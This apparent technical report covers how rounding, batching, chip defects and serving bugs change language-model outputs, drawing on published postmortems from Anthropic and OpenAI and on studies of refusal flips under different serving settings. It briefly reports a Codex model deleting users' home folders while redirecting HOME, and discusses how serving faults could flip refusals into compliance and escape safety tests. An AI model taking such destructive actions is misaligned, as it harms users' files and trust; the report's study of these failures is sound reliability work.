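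Rounding can change a model's score on mathematics tests. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights at temperature 0 under 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. Two of the models were reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. The table gives the standard deviation of each model's score across the 12 configurations, in percentage points, on AIME'24 (30 problems from an American mathematics competition) and MATH500 (500 problems).

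| Model | AIME'24, bf16 | AIME'24, fp16 | AIME'24, fp32 | MATH500, bf16 | MATH500, fp32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The 9.15 is the "9%" that other papers often quote. It is a standard deviation, so the best and worst configurations were further apart than that. But each AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a standard deviation of 9.15 amounts to fewer than three problems. On the larger MATH500, the same model varied by only about one point, although the wording changed between configurations for more than 90% of the problems. Most of these changes evidently didn't affect whether the final answer was correct. The length of the AIME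 answers was much less stable, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

The probabilities varied more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on the A100 than on the L40S. They also varied more with small batches than with large ones, which Yuan and colleagues did not expect. The researchers suggest that small batches need more sequential steps in which errors accumulate, but they did not test this explanation.

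Scores from random sampling also vary across configurations, but averaging over many runs reduces the variation. With 16 runs per problem in bf16, the average AIME score of the model in the first row had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 runs, the standard deviation was 0.4 points. Yuan and colleagues recommend many sampled runs with error bars, or fp32 for a single run at temperature 0.

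Cooper and colleagues repeated this kind of test on the A100, L40S and H100. Depending on the model and benchmark, between 31% and 100% of problems produced different text on at least one pair of GPUs. On a single GPU, changing only the make-up of the batch altered up to 25% of the texts. They also found that Llama 3.2's chat template inserts the current date into the prompt, so a test that runs past midnight compares different prompts. In their tests, this produced differences of up to 37.6% that looked like hardware effects.

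### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to calculate more precisely. Full fp32 takes about twice the memory and time of bf16, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores most of the weights in bf16 and converts them to fp32 just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than full fp32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers still diverged. More precision can't eliminate the divergence, because the number of positions close enough to flip shrinks only in proportion to the rounding error. A tenfold gain in precision leaves about a tenth of the flips. In tests by Cooper and colleagues, LayerCast left differences in five of twelve combinations of model and benchmark, affecting at most 0.51% of problems.

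Another approach is to fix the order of addition. The kernels from Thinking Machines divide each matrix multiplication the same way for all batch sizes. For attention, they fix the size of each piece, so 1,000 cached tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232. A request then gets the same bits whatever else is in the batch, a property called batch invariance. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention kernel.

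SGLang adopted these kernels for its deterministic mode. In a test with 50 trials per prompt, LMSYS found up to 18 different outputs for one prompt in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. The average slowdown was 34%, and LMSYS recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. At launch, the mode did not support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and was deterministic only on one or two GPUs.

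A single request that requires a deterministic answer slows down every request in its batch. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests in SGLang, which together produced 931 tokens per second in normal mode. When one of the 11 required a deterministic answer, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415 tokens per second. The loss in speed varies by kernel and case. Thinking Machines puts it at about 20% for matrix multiplication, while Gond and colleagues measured up to 63% for one layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

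vLLM has a similar mode. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, it is still in beta, runs on certain Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips, and has a list of models on which the developers have checked it. The guarantee does not yet hold for some models split across chips, because the method of combining partial results can change with the batch size when the array has an awkward size. All the models on the list avoid this.

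Such a mode may not work even when it is switched on. In *Batch-invariance*, a student project, Yang, In and Zhang (2025) tried the first version of vLLM's mode and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant on their machines. They did not test Qwen3-8B, the model for which the developers had claimed success, so the result may not apply to that model. *Investigating Flaky test_eagle_dp*, a post on a personal blog, describes a vLLM test that sometimes failed on Nvidia's L4 GPUs with the mode switched on but passed on other hardware.

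Newer systems try to keep the fast kernels, most of which give a request the same result at any position in the batch as long as the batch's shape stays the same. LLM-42, from Gond and colleagues, generates tokens normally, then recalculates them in groups of typically 32 to 64, in a pass that always has the same shape. If the tokens match, the server releases them. If they differ, it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch and the corrected token, then continues from there. Only requests that ask for a deterministic answer go through this check, so the example with 11 requests ran at 911 tokens per second.

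CoRun, the system by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, keeps the shape constant by processing each prompt alone and filling every decode batch to the maximum size with dummy entries. *Detent* (2026) observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, so the batch affects the result only by changing which kernel is used. It fixes the values that determine this choice.

ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, also covers different types of GPU. It avoids tensor cores and uses basic arithmetic instructions whose results follow a published standard. The matrix multiplications then gave identical bits on all three types of GPU, but attention still differed on the H100. This difference changed one of 381,426 tokens on one benchmark and did not affect the final answer.

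| Remedy | Reported cost | What can still change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| LayerCast | Reads weights from memory at fp32 size (Cooper and colleagues) | GPU type and batch size, though rarely |
| ReproFuse | 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast | Attention on another type of GPU |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% slower on average (LMSYS); 1.59 to 6.34 times the normal time per token (*Detent*) | At launch, a split across more than two chips |
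| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times the normal time per token (*Detent*) | Batch size, for some models split across chips |
| LLM-42 | Up to 11% of tokens computed again | Another type of GPU |
| CoRun | 32.6 milliseconds per decode step instead of 19.4 | Hardware, kernel version, number format, split across chips |

These figures come from different models, chips and loads, so they do not form a ranking. Most come from the developers of a competing or improved method, who have a reason to pick cases where the older method does badly.

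Given this overhead, few operators will want invariant kernels for all their traffic. The Chinese company DeepSeek is an exception. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its report on the model of that name, describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference and claims "minimal performance overhead". *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) explains that DeepSeek replaced Nvidia's cuBLAS library, which picks a kernel according to the matrix dimensions, with its own, and dropped split-K wherever it could. If the overhead is as small as claimed, other companies could use one set of kernels for both testing and production.

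### Reproducible answers can be wrong

Batch invariance keeps an answer the same without ensuring that it is right. An attention kernel that skips the first 4,000 tokens of a conversation can still be batch-invariant. Because it skips them every time, a test that only compares repeated runs will miss the error.

A second limit matters more for safety tests, because an evaluator may use vLLM's batch-invariant mode to get stable results while the operator serves customers in normal mode. The evaluator's server then uses different attention kernels and a different way of combining results across chips, and on some Nvidia GPUs it runs certain models without torch.compile. A bug in the production kernels or the compiled model would not appear in the test. Even without a bug, the model may refuse slightly different prompts in the two modes.

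Exact reproducibility is very useful for finding bugs. Normally, an engineer comparing two runs has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, and a bug that causes a smaller difference can go unnoticed. Thinking Machines criticizes the habit of raising the tolerance when a test fails. If the two runs should match bit for bit, the engineer needs no tolerance, and even one wrong digit is reason to investigate.

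### Defective chips

Sometimes the hardware itself calculates wrongly. A manufacturing flaw or wear can make a circuit too slow or too weak for certain inputs, perhaps only at a particular temperature or voltage. Data-centre chips detect and correct many memory errors, but they generally do not check the result of each multiplication, so the program continues with the wrong number. Engineers call this *silent data corruption*.

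The best-known figures for defective chips are from 2021 and cover ordinary processors (CPUs), not the accelerators that run language models. Google's *Cores That Don't Count* reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines. Meta's *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* reported hundreds of faulty processors in a fleet of hundreds of thousands of machines. Both counts include only detected defects.

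*Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which OpenAI engineers investigated crashes in Rockset, a database system that ChatGPT uses to search conversations and connected data. In some crashes, a function had tried to return to address zero. In others, the stack pointer, a number in the processor that marks the current position in the program's working memory, was off by 8 bytes. Nothing in the program could plausibly have changed it by that amount.

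The engineers first assumed that all the crashes had one cause, and they ruled out defective hardware because the crashes occurred in several regions and on several types of machine. After studying individual crashes without success, they had ChatGPT write a script that sorted every crash of the previous year by its symptoms. The crashes fell into two distinct groups. Those with a shifted stack pointer all came from one region and had begun on a clear date. They occurred on several virtual machines, but the pattern suggested that these ran on a single physical computer. These crashes stopped once the engineers took that computer out of service.

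The other group came from a software bug that had been in GNU libunwind, a widely used library for handling errors in programs, for more than 18 years. When a program recovers from an error, the library restores the processor's earlier state from a record in memory. The operating system could overwrite this record, but only if a signal, a brief interruption of the program, arrived during a single instruction lasting about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

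Rockset received such a signal about every hundredth of a second of computing time, so each recovery had roughly a 1 in 100 million chance of going wrong. An overloaded machine could go through 10,000 recoveries per second, or about one crash every 10,000 seconds (just under three hours). The bug became visible only after OpenAI changed its signal handling in a way that used more memory and then increased the load. Bronson's colleagues switched to another library and sent a fix to the developers of GNU libunwind.

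This fault was in a data service, and people noticed it because programs crashed. On a chip that runs the model itself, a wrong result might only change the text. If the lowest bit of the bf16 number 12 is wrong, the number becomes 12.0625. That error is the same size as ordinary rounding and would rarely matter in a logit. If the highest bit of the exponent is wrong, the number becomes practically zero, which in a logit could remove the most likely token from consideration. Errors in earlier layers can spread to every later token through the key-value cache.

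To screen for defective chips, operators can run calculations with known results on each chip and compare the output. Passing this test doesn't rule out a defect. OpenAI's engineers tested the suspect computer for several weeks and never reproduced the error. Operators can also replay real requests on a second chip of the same type. With batch-invariant kernels, two healthy chips running the same software should return identical bits. Differences that recur on the same chip across requests suggest that it is defective.

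A safety test is unlikely to run on a defective chip by chance. If one chip in 1,000 were faulty and a test ran on eight chips, the probability of including a faulty one would be about 0.8%. Repeating the test on the same eight chips would not raise that probability. Operators are more likely to find a faulty chip if they record which machine handled each request, because they can then see whether odd answers cluster on one machine. After the Rockset crashes, OpenAI started logging the processor's internal state at every crash. It also now usually reuses virtual machines instead of constantly replacing them, which makes a bad computer easier to spot.

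## Documented failures in deployed services

A few companies have explained publicly, mostly after users complained, why their language models answered badly for a time. These accounts are the best available evidence on bugs in closed services, but outsiders cannot check them.

### ChatGPT in February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT gave some users text that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces this to an optimization that introduced a bug in the step where the model chooses the number that identifies the next token. The chosen numbers were slightly wrong, and because neighbouring numbers can stand for unrelated words, a small error can turn a sentence into nonsense. The hardware setup triggered the bug, as the kernels gave incorrect results "when used in certain GPU configurations".

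OpenAI posted its first notice at 11:40 p.m., reported seven minutes later that it had identified the problem, and declared the service normal at 7:14 the next morning. It did not disclose the GPU configurations involved, the share of conversations affected or the tests the change had passed. Nonsensical output is easy to recognize, which probably helped OpenAI repair the fault within hours. Anthropic needed weeks to fix the faults it found in Claude a year and a half later.

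### Three overlapping bugs in Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs (tensor processing units) and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's Claude API or the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. The company aims for the same quality everywhere, so it has to check each infrastructure change on every platform. InfoQ (2025) quoted Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, who called serving a model on three platforms with strict equivalence "a whole other level" of difficulty.

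In early August 2025, some users began to complain about Claude's answers. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback, but it opened an investigation late in the month, when they had become more frequent and persistent. Its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (17 September 2025) describes three bugs that were active at the same time.

| Bug | Models | Began | Ended | Published share of requests |
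|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | 5 August | Fix deployed from 4 September, complete by 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted tokens | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 25 August | 28 August (Opus), 2 September (Sonnet) | None |
| Approximate top-k | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku), 12 September (Opus 3) | None |

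Anthropic's public account changed several times before this. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, copied an early notice in which Anthropic reported lower quality in Opus 4.1 from 17:30 UTC on 25 August to 02:00 on 28 August. Anthropic attributed the problem to a rollout of its inference software. On 9 September, Willison (2025) quoted another notice, about one bug in Sonnet 4 and a separate one in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4.

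In that notice, Anthropic gave 4 September as the end of the longer Sonnet 4 problem. According to the postmortem, engineers began deploying the fix that day but did not finish the rollout on the company's own platform until 16 September. An outside tester who relied on the notice and tested Sonnet 4 on 10 September may therefore still have had occasional requests sent to the wrong server.

### The routing error

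On 5 August, the router began sending some Sonnet 4 requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming context window (the maximum sequence length) of one million tokens. Short requests received worse answers on these servers, and Anthropic does not explain why. Methods for extending a model to very long inputs can change how it represents token positions, which may reduce quality on short inputs, but something else in the configuration could also have been the cause.

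The error affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to load balancing (the system that spreads requests across servers) unintentionally sent many more short requests to the long-context servers. The worst hour was on 31 August. The error was much rarer on the cloud services, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A tester using Bedrock would have been far less likely to encounter it than one using the Claude API, even though both were testing a model called Sonnet 4.

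About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Even a low error rate can affect many users. If each request had independently had a 0.8% chance of being misdirected, about 55% of users who sent 100 requests would have had at least one misdirected.

Anthropic's routing was "sticky", however, so once a request reached a wrong server, follow-up messages tended to go there too. In the extreme case, with 1,000 users sending 100 messages each, 8 users would receive all 800 poor answers and the other 992 would receive none. Anthropic did receive contradictory reports, with some users seeing persistent problems and others none.

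Engineers fixed the fault by correcting the routing logic. Testing the long-context servers with long inputs, or the ordinary servers with short ones, could not have revealed it, because the fault was that some requests went to the wrong servers.

### Corrupted tokens on TPU servers

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind the Claude API. A performance optimization then occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers with Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault did not affect Bedrock or Vertex AI.

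The dates for Opus 4.1 match the 56.5 hours in the notice Willison copied, so that notice probably concerned this bug. Anthropic does not say what share of requests the bug affected. It rolled the change back on 2 September and added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process. This check can catch a Thai word in an English answer, but not a wrong English word or a missing bracket.

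### The top-k bug

The third fault was in the sampling step and went unnoticed for months. Claude's servers use *top-p sampling*. They rank the tokens by probability, keep the most likely ones until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draw the next token from these. This excludes the many thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but would together turn up now and then. The models run on tens of chips or more, so the servers must combine probabilities from different chips to rank the tokens.

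In December 2024, engineers discovered that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, when that token should always be selected. They deployed a workaround.

The cause was a mismatch in precision. The models computed their probabilities in bf16, but the TPU's vector processor works in fp32. XLA, the TPU compiler, may convert some operations to fp32 because they run faster that way, and the setting *xla_allow_excess_precision* permits this by default. Two operations that had to agree on the most probable token could therefore use slightly different values.

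As a simplified example of how a token can disappear in this way, suppose one operation calculates the highest probability as 0.900, and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second operation reads the same probability in bf16, where numbers of this size are about 0.004 apart, it gets 0.898 and discards the most probable token.

By August 2025, Anthropic had concluded that this was expected behaviour of the compiler setting. It rewrote the sampling code to fix the precision problem and deployed the new version on 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both dates). The engineers also removed the December workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

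That workaround had been hiding a different fault. The servers used an operation called *approximate top-k* to find the most likely tokens quickly, and the compiler had translated it wrongly for TPUs. The operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, even for a prompt that had worked on the previous request, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

The bug also appeared or disappeared depending on factors that should not matter, such as which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. This is probably because a change in one place can alter how the compiler translates the operations around it. Turning on debugging tools can make such a change, in which case the engineer is examining a different program from the one that failed. Anthropic's test code gave correct results on CPUs, so a developer who ran it only there would have missed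 the bug.

Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the new code. It did the same for Opus 3, where complaints fitted the same pattern, and for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although its engineers could not reproduce the bug there. For a lasting fix, the engineers replaced approximate top-k with an exact version, moved some further operations to fp32 and worked with the XLA team on the compiler. The exact version had once been too slow, but they found during the investigation that it no longer was.

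The repair can change answers slightly, because tokens near the top-p threshold may now fall on the other side of it. Anthropic says that in rare cases users may benefit from adjusting their threshold. A tester comparing Claude's answers from before and after the repair should therefore expect small differences, even on requests the bug never affected.

### How approximate top-k should work

*TPU-KNN* (Chern, Hechtman and colleagues, 2022) introduced the operation for nearest-neighbour search, in which a program compares a query, such as an image, with a large database and returns the K most similar items. Finding the K highest scores in a language model's vocabulary is the same problem.

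TPUs multiply matrices very quickly but are much slower at simple operations such as comparing two numbers. Chern and colleagues calculate that for vectors of 128 numbers, a fourth-generation TPU can do only about four such operations per score before they slow down the matrix multiplication, while an Nvidia A100 can do about 16. Selecting the top K scores exactly takes more operations than either limit allows, so Chern and colleagues looked for a method that uses fewer and is nearly always right.

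Their method divides the scores into L groups, called *bins*, and keeps only the highest score in each bin. This takes three simple operations per score. A second step then sorts the L survivors and returns the top K. Suppose there are eight scores in four bins:

(12, 11) (3, 7) (5, 2) (9, 4)

The remaining values are 12, 7, 5 and 9. The top three of these are 12, 9 and 7, but the correct top three are 12, 11 and 9. The 11 was dropped because it shared a bin with the 12.

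Chern and colleagues measure accuracy by *recall*, the share of the true top K that the method returns. If the top scores fall into bins at random, the expected recall is

((L − 1) / L)^(K − 1)

With 180 bins and K = 10, this gives about 95%, the default target in their software. The method misses the second-highest score with probability 1/L and is more likely to miss lower scores.

For K = 1 the exponent is zero, so the expected recall is exactly 1. The highest score overall is also the highest in its bin, so the first step always keeps it, even if the scores are not spread at random. A correct version of approximate top-k may therefore drop a few less likely tokens but should never drop the most likely one. Anthropic had accepted small errors among the least likely tokens in exchange for speed.

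In a test with 1,024 queries and about a million database items, Chern and colleagues needed 2.6 milliseconds with the new operation and 24.9 with the same method built from standard operations. To achieve this speed, they let the compiler decide some details, including which score goes into which bin. The program also needs an extra step to mask empty places when the number of scores is not a power of two, which is often true of vocabularies. Either the bin assignment or the masking could in principle fail only for some tensor shapes, but Anthropic does not say where the compiler went wrong.

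Losing the top token can change an answer far more than rounding does. If "Sorry" has a probability of 97%, "Sure" 2% and all other tokens together 1%, the model will almost always begin with a refusal. If the bug drops "Sorry", "Sure" has two thirds of the remaining probability. This example is hypothetical, as Anthropic reports no case in which the bug turned a refusal into an answer.

### Why Anthropic found the bugs late

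Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the model by hand, and the company releases changes to a small "canary" group first. These checks did not stop the three bugs. Anthropic says its evaluations did not capture the problems users described, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a test that grades only the final number in a math problem would give full marks to an answer with a stray Chinese character in the middle.

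The company also relied too heavily on evaluations whose scores varied from run to run, so a small decline was hard to see. (A later section covers how large a decline must be for a test to detect it.) The bugs overlapped, and each produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the problem harder to diagnose. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's load balancing change, which looked routine.

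Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts when its engineers may look at conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. The engineers therefore often lacked the exchanges they needed to reproduce a bug and depended on users to send examples.

Anthropic promised to develop evaluations that distinguish more reliably between working and broken implementations, and to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also announced better tools for investigating user complaints without compromising privacy. Testing in production addresses the routing error most directly, because test prompts pass through the same router as users' prompts. But at the initial rate of misrouting, only about four in 500 test prompts would have gone to the wrong servers.

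Anthropic also stated that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This statement is about deliberate decisions, but the top-k bug depended on batch size, which usually rises and falls with traffic, so a user could have seen quality change with the load.

### OpenAI's Codex investigation

OpenAI received similar complaints that autumn about Codex, its programming agent, and they increased around the launch of the model GPT-5-Codex on 15 September 2025. The company saw no sign of a problem in its own use or its main product statistics, but it assigned a group of engineers to propose causes and test them one at a time. On 31 October, Tibo and the Codex team reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) that they had found no single large fault. They blamed a mixture of smaller problems and gradual changes in behaviour.

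OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of chip that served Codex to look for effects of hardware. It also trained statistical models to find out what predicted whether users kept using the product from hour to hour. The inputs included the hardware, server cluster, software version and time of day. Some older hardware did slightly worse in the evaluations, and the retention analysis gave this some support, so the company removed that hardware from service.

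Tibo does not specify the hardware, the size of the difference or its cause. Rounding, a bug in the code for those chips and defective chips are all possible. Removing the machines protects users in each case, but a bug in code shared with other hardware could reappear there.

OpenAI found a bug in *constrained sampling*, a method that limits the choice of tokens so that the output follows a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, and the model sometimes switched languages mid-sentence. In one example, an English explanation of code continues in Korean. OpenAI estimated that the bug affected less than 0.25% of sessions and planned to release a fix within days. The Thai and Chinese characters in Claude's output looked much the same to users but came from an optimization on TPUs, so an engineer could not have known where to search from the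 symptom alone.

Other causes had little to do with the servers. When a conversation nearly fills the context window, Codex replaces it with a summary, and evaluations confirmed that quality fell with each summary in a session. The team also compared the exact tokens that reached the model across several months of software versions. It found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools and concluded that they made no difference.

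Several of OpenAI's measures addressed differences between its own setup and its customers'. It moved all employees to the same setup as outside users. It removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more. It also improved the feedback command in Codex so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the hardware that had processed it.

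### A bug that needed an idle hour

Six months later, complaints about Claude Code led Anthropic to publish another postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026). It again describes three separate problems, this time in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic says its API and the software that runs the model were unaffected.

On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium to shorten waiting times. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to at most 25 words and final answers to at most 100 words unless the task required more. Weeks of internal testing had shown no decline, but scores on one evaluation in a broader set run later fell by 3%, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April. In both cases the software did what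 its developers intended, so neither change was a bug.

The remaining problem was a bug triggered when a user returned to a Claude Code session after more than an hour. Claude Code was meant to delete the model's older reasoning once at that point, to save time and cost. Instead, it deleted reasoning again at every later turn and kept only the most recent block. Claude continued working, but with less and less record of why it had made earlier decisions. Users saw repetition, forgetfulness and odd choices of tools. The deletions also prevented the servers from reusing cached text, which Anthropic believes is why some customers reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

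This bug was active from 26 March to 10 April. It had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Most tests do not wait an hour between two messages. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company. One of them, a change in how Claude Code displays reasoning, suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tested the version that customers used. Engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. When they later had Claude Code review the faulty code with access to all the relevant files, it found the bug using Opus 4.7 but not Opus 4.6.

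In this case, Claude Code had damaged the prompt, which the servers then processed correctly, so the serving configuration did not cause the failure. A tester who sent the original conversation directly to the API would have received normal answers at any batch size and on any chip. The 2025 bugs changed the answers to intact prompts, so finding them required testing across serving configurations.

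As a remedy, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code, a step OpenAI had already taken with Codex. Anthropic also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each change to Claude Code's standing instructions and more gradually release changes that might reduce quality.

### Later reports from 2026

Further complaints and notices later in 2026 contained far less technical detail. *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*, by Editor J, reports that OpenAI's Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, acknowledged on 15 May that two bugs had degraded GPT-5.5 in Codex over the previous 48 hours, and said the next day that they were fixed. This second-hand account does not identify the bugs, so they may have been in Codex itself rather than in the software that runs the model.

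In late June, a user reported on Codex's public bug tracker that the same model showed a strange pattern (issue 30364). *GPT-5.5's reasoning gets stuck at 516 tokens* (2026) describes his audit of 390,195 responses. On some complex programming tasks, the model replied unusually fast and gave a wrong answer after using exactly 516 reasoning tokens. Reasoning length normally varies from task to task, so a cluster at one exact number suggests that something cut the reasoning off. The cause could be a bug, a deliberate limit or a setting in the user's software, and token counts are not enough to determine which.

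Status notices are even harder to interpret. On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) opened with a warning of a potential issue in three parts of the company's API, but gave no cause or symptoms. A month later, Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reported a rise in errors on requests. Such errors normally leave users without an answer, whereas the bugs of 2025 gave them wrong answers. Companies use much the same phrase for both problems, so counting notices of "degraded performance" would not show how often models silently give wrong answers.

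### Reports of harmful output

In their accounts of these serving faults, the companies do not report that any model gave dangerous instructions or stopped refusing harmful requests, or that they checked for this. Anthropic lists safety evaluations among its usual pre-release tests, but it publishes no refusal rates for the misrouted requests or for the batch sizes at which approximate top-k failed.

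User complaints are unlikely to fill this gap, because someone who asks for help with a weapon and receives it has no reason to report the answer, unlike someone who finds Thai characters in a recipe. Anthropic's restrictions on reading conversations also make engineers less likely to come across such an answer.

Willison (2026) quotes Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted Codex users' files in July 2026. Most of these users had given Codex full access to their computers without a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can change. The model tried to redirect HOME, the setting that points to a user's personal folder, to a temporary directory, and deleted the personal folder by mistake. Sottiaux attributes this to an error by the model and does not mention a serving fault. But a serving fault that corrupted a single token in a command could delete the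 same folder, so users can't tell from the lost files alone which of the two was responsible.

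## Whether serving settings change refusals and other safety results

The companies' accounts of serving faults contain no refusal rates, so the evidence on refusals comes from experiments on open models. Researchers run a model on their own server, send it the same harmful prompts under two serving configurations, and count the *refusal flips*, the prompts on which the model switches from refusing to complying or the reverse. Most of these experiments measure the effects of rounding and compression in software that works as intended, so they provide only indirect evidence of what a bug could do.

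### Why prompts near the line change first

*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) cites earlier research showing that refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. Rounding can turn "Sorry" into "Sure" only where the two have nearly equal logits. "Sorry" might lead by 10 points on a request for a bomb recipe, but by only 0.03 on a question about picking a lock.

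*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that batching changed the top token in one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, only where the two highest logits were nearly tied. The experiment ran the same texts through the model one at a time and in a batch of 32, then compared the top token at 32,640 positions. It differed at 62 of them (0.19%), and at all 62 the two highest logits were less than 0.05 apart. Only 4.3% of all positions had a gap that small. A second run without batching changed nothing.

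A larger disturbance reaches prompts further from the line. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) gives a formula for this in reward models, which score other models' answers. If m is the lead of one option over another, and σ is the typical size of the error that quantization adds to that lead, the probability of a flip is

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below x. A lead equal to σ gives a probability of 16%, a lead of 2σ gives 2.3%, and a lead of 3σ gives 0.1%. In 30 combinations of reward model and quantization method, between 88.9% and 100% of flips occurred at leads below 2σ.

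The measured flip rate therefore depends heavily on the prompts. The same configuration change may produce no flips on blatant requests for weapons but many on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request.

### Batch size

The most direct evidence on batch size comes from the four studies that Kadadekar combined into the paired testing protocol in May 2026. All four use temperature 0.

Study A tested three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at batch sizes from 1 to 32. The safety prompts were harmful requests, jailbreaks and questions about social bias, and the capability questions came from tests such as MMLU. Changing the batch size changed the automatic scorer's label in 0.51% of the safety cases and 0.14% of the capability cases. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real. In most of the others, the scorer had wrongly changed its label because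 of a trivial difference, such as a refusal in different words.

Kadadekar estimates from this review that about 0.16% of cases really changed. That is close to the uncorrected rate for capability questions, so the scorer may have caused much of the apparent difference between safety and capability results.

Study B extended the test to 15 models and 127,224 answers. Safety labels changed 0.94 times as often as capability labels, so Study B did not reproduce the difference found in Study A. The rate of safety changes ranged from 0% to 2.39% across models, and the type of safety training did not predict which models were unstable. The best predictor was how often a model's wording changed with the batch size, with a correlation of 0.909 (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Some correlation is inevitable because a label can change only if the text does, but testers can still use wording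 changes to decide which models to examine more closely.

In Study B, 159 answers flipped from complying to refusing and 81 flipped the other way. Kadadekar scored the answers by matching text patterns and did not correct the scores by hand, so the true flip rates could be lower, as they were in Study A.

Study C tested whether the other requests in a batch affect safety results. Kadadekar collected 14,250 records, using five mixtures of neighbouring requests at a batch size of 8, and found no overall effect. But the study could detect only differences of about 4.7 percentage points or more. It would probably miss a one-point change, which could lead a service that receives 100,000 harmful requests a day to answer 1,000 more of them.

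The individual flips in Study C were more worrying because 28 of the 31 were towards unsafe answers, the opposite of the tendency in Study B. This is too lopsided to dismiss as chance, but 31 flips is a small sample. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that requests had shared a batch, so many of the comparisons may not have involved a shared batch.

Study D reran 55 candidate flips from Study A on an H100. With vLLM's standard kernels, 22 of the 55 labels changed. With the batch-invariant kernels, which fix the order of addition, no labels or texts changed. Kadadekar had selected these prompts for their instability, so 22 out of 55 is not a general flip rate.

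These results come from a workshop paper by one independent researcher. The models were small, only one reviewer checked the candidates, and no study used random sampling or a large model split across many chips. The maximum sequence length was 2,048 tokens, so the studies could not have detected bugs that occur only in longer conversations.

### Rounding and bugs

Study D makes rounding the most likely cause of the flips in Study A, but it doesn't rule out a bug in the standard kernels, because switching kernels would also remove such a bug. The four studies suggest that rounding from batching changes few safety results in the tested models. They don't show how many refusals a bug would change.

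A bug can affect prompts that are far from the model's decision boundary. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) found a clear example in text classifiers, models that label a text as, say, "positive" or "negative". They trained 180 small classifiers and ran them under different serving configurations. In fp32, changing the batch shape changed no labels. In lower precision, labels changed mainly when two labels were nearly tied.

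Changing the amount of padding had a much larger effect. Programs add these filler tokens to shorter texts so they can process texts of different lengths together. Some of the classifiers put the padding on the left and counted it when numbering each token's position. A 20-token text had positions 12 to 31 in a 32-column array but 44 to 63 in a 64-column array, so the model received different input for the same text.

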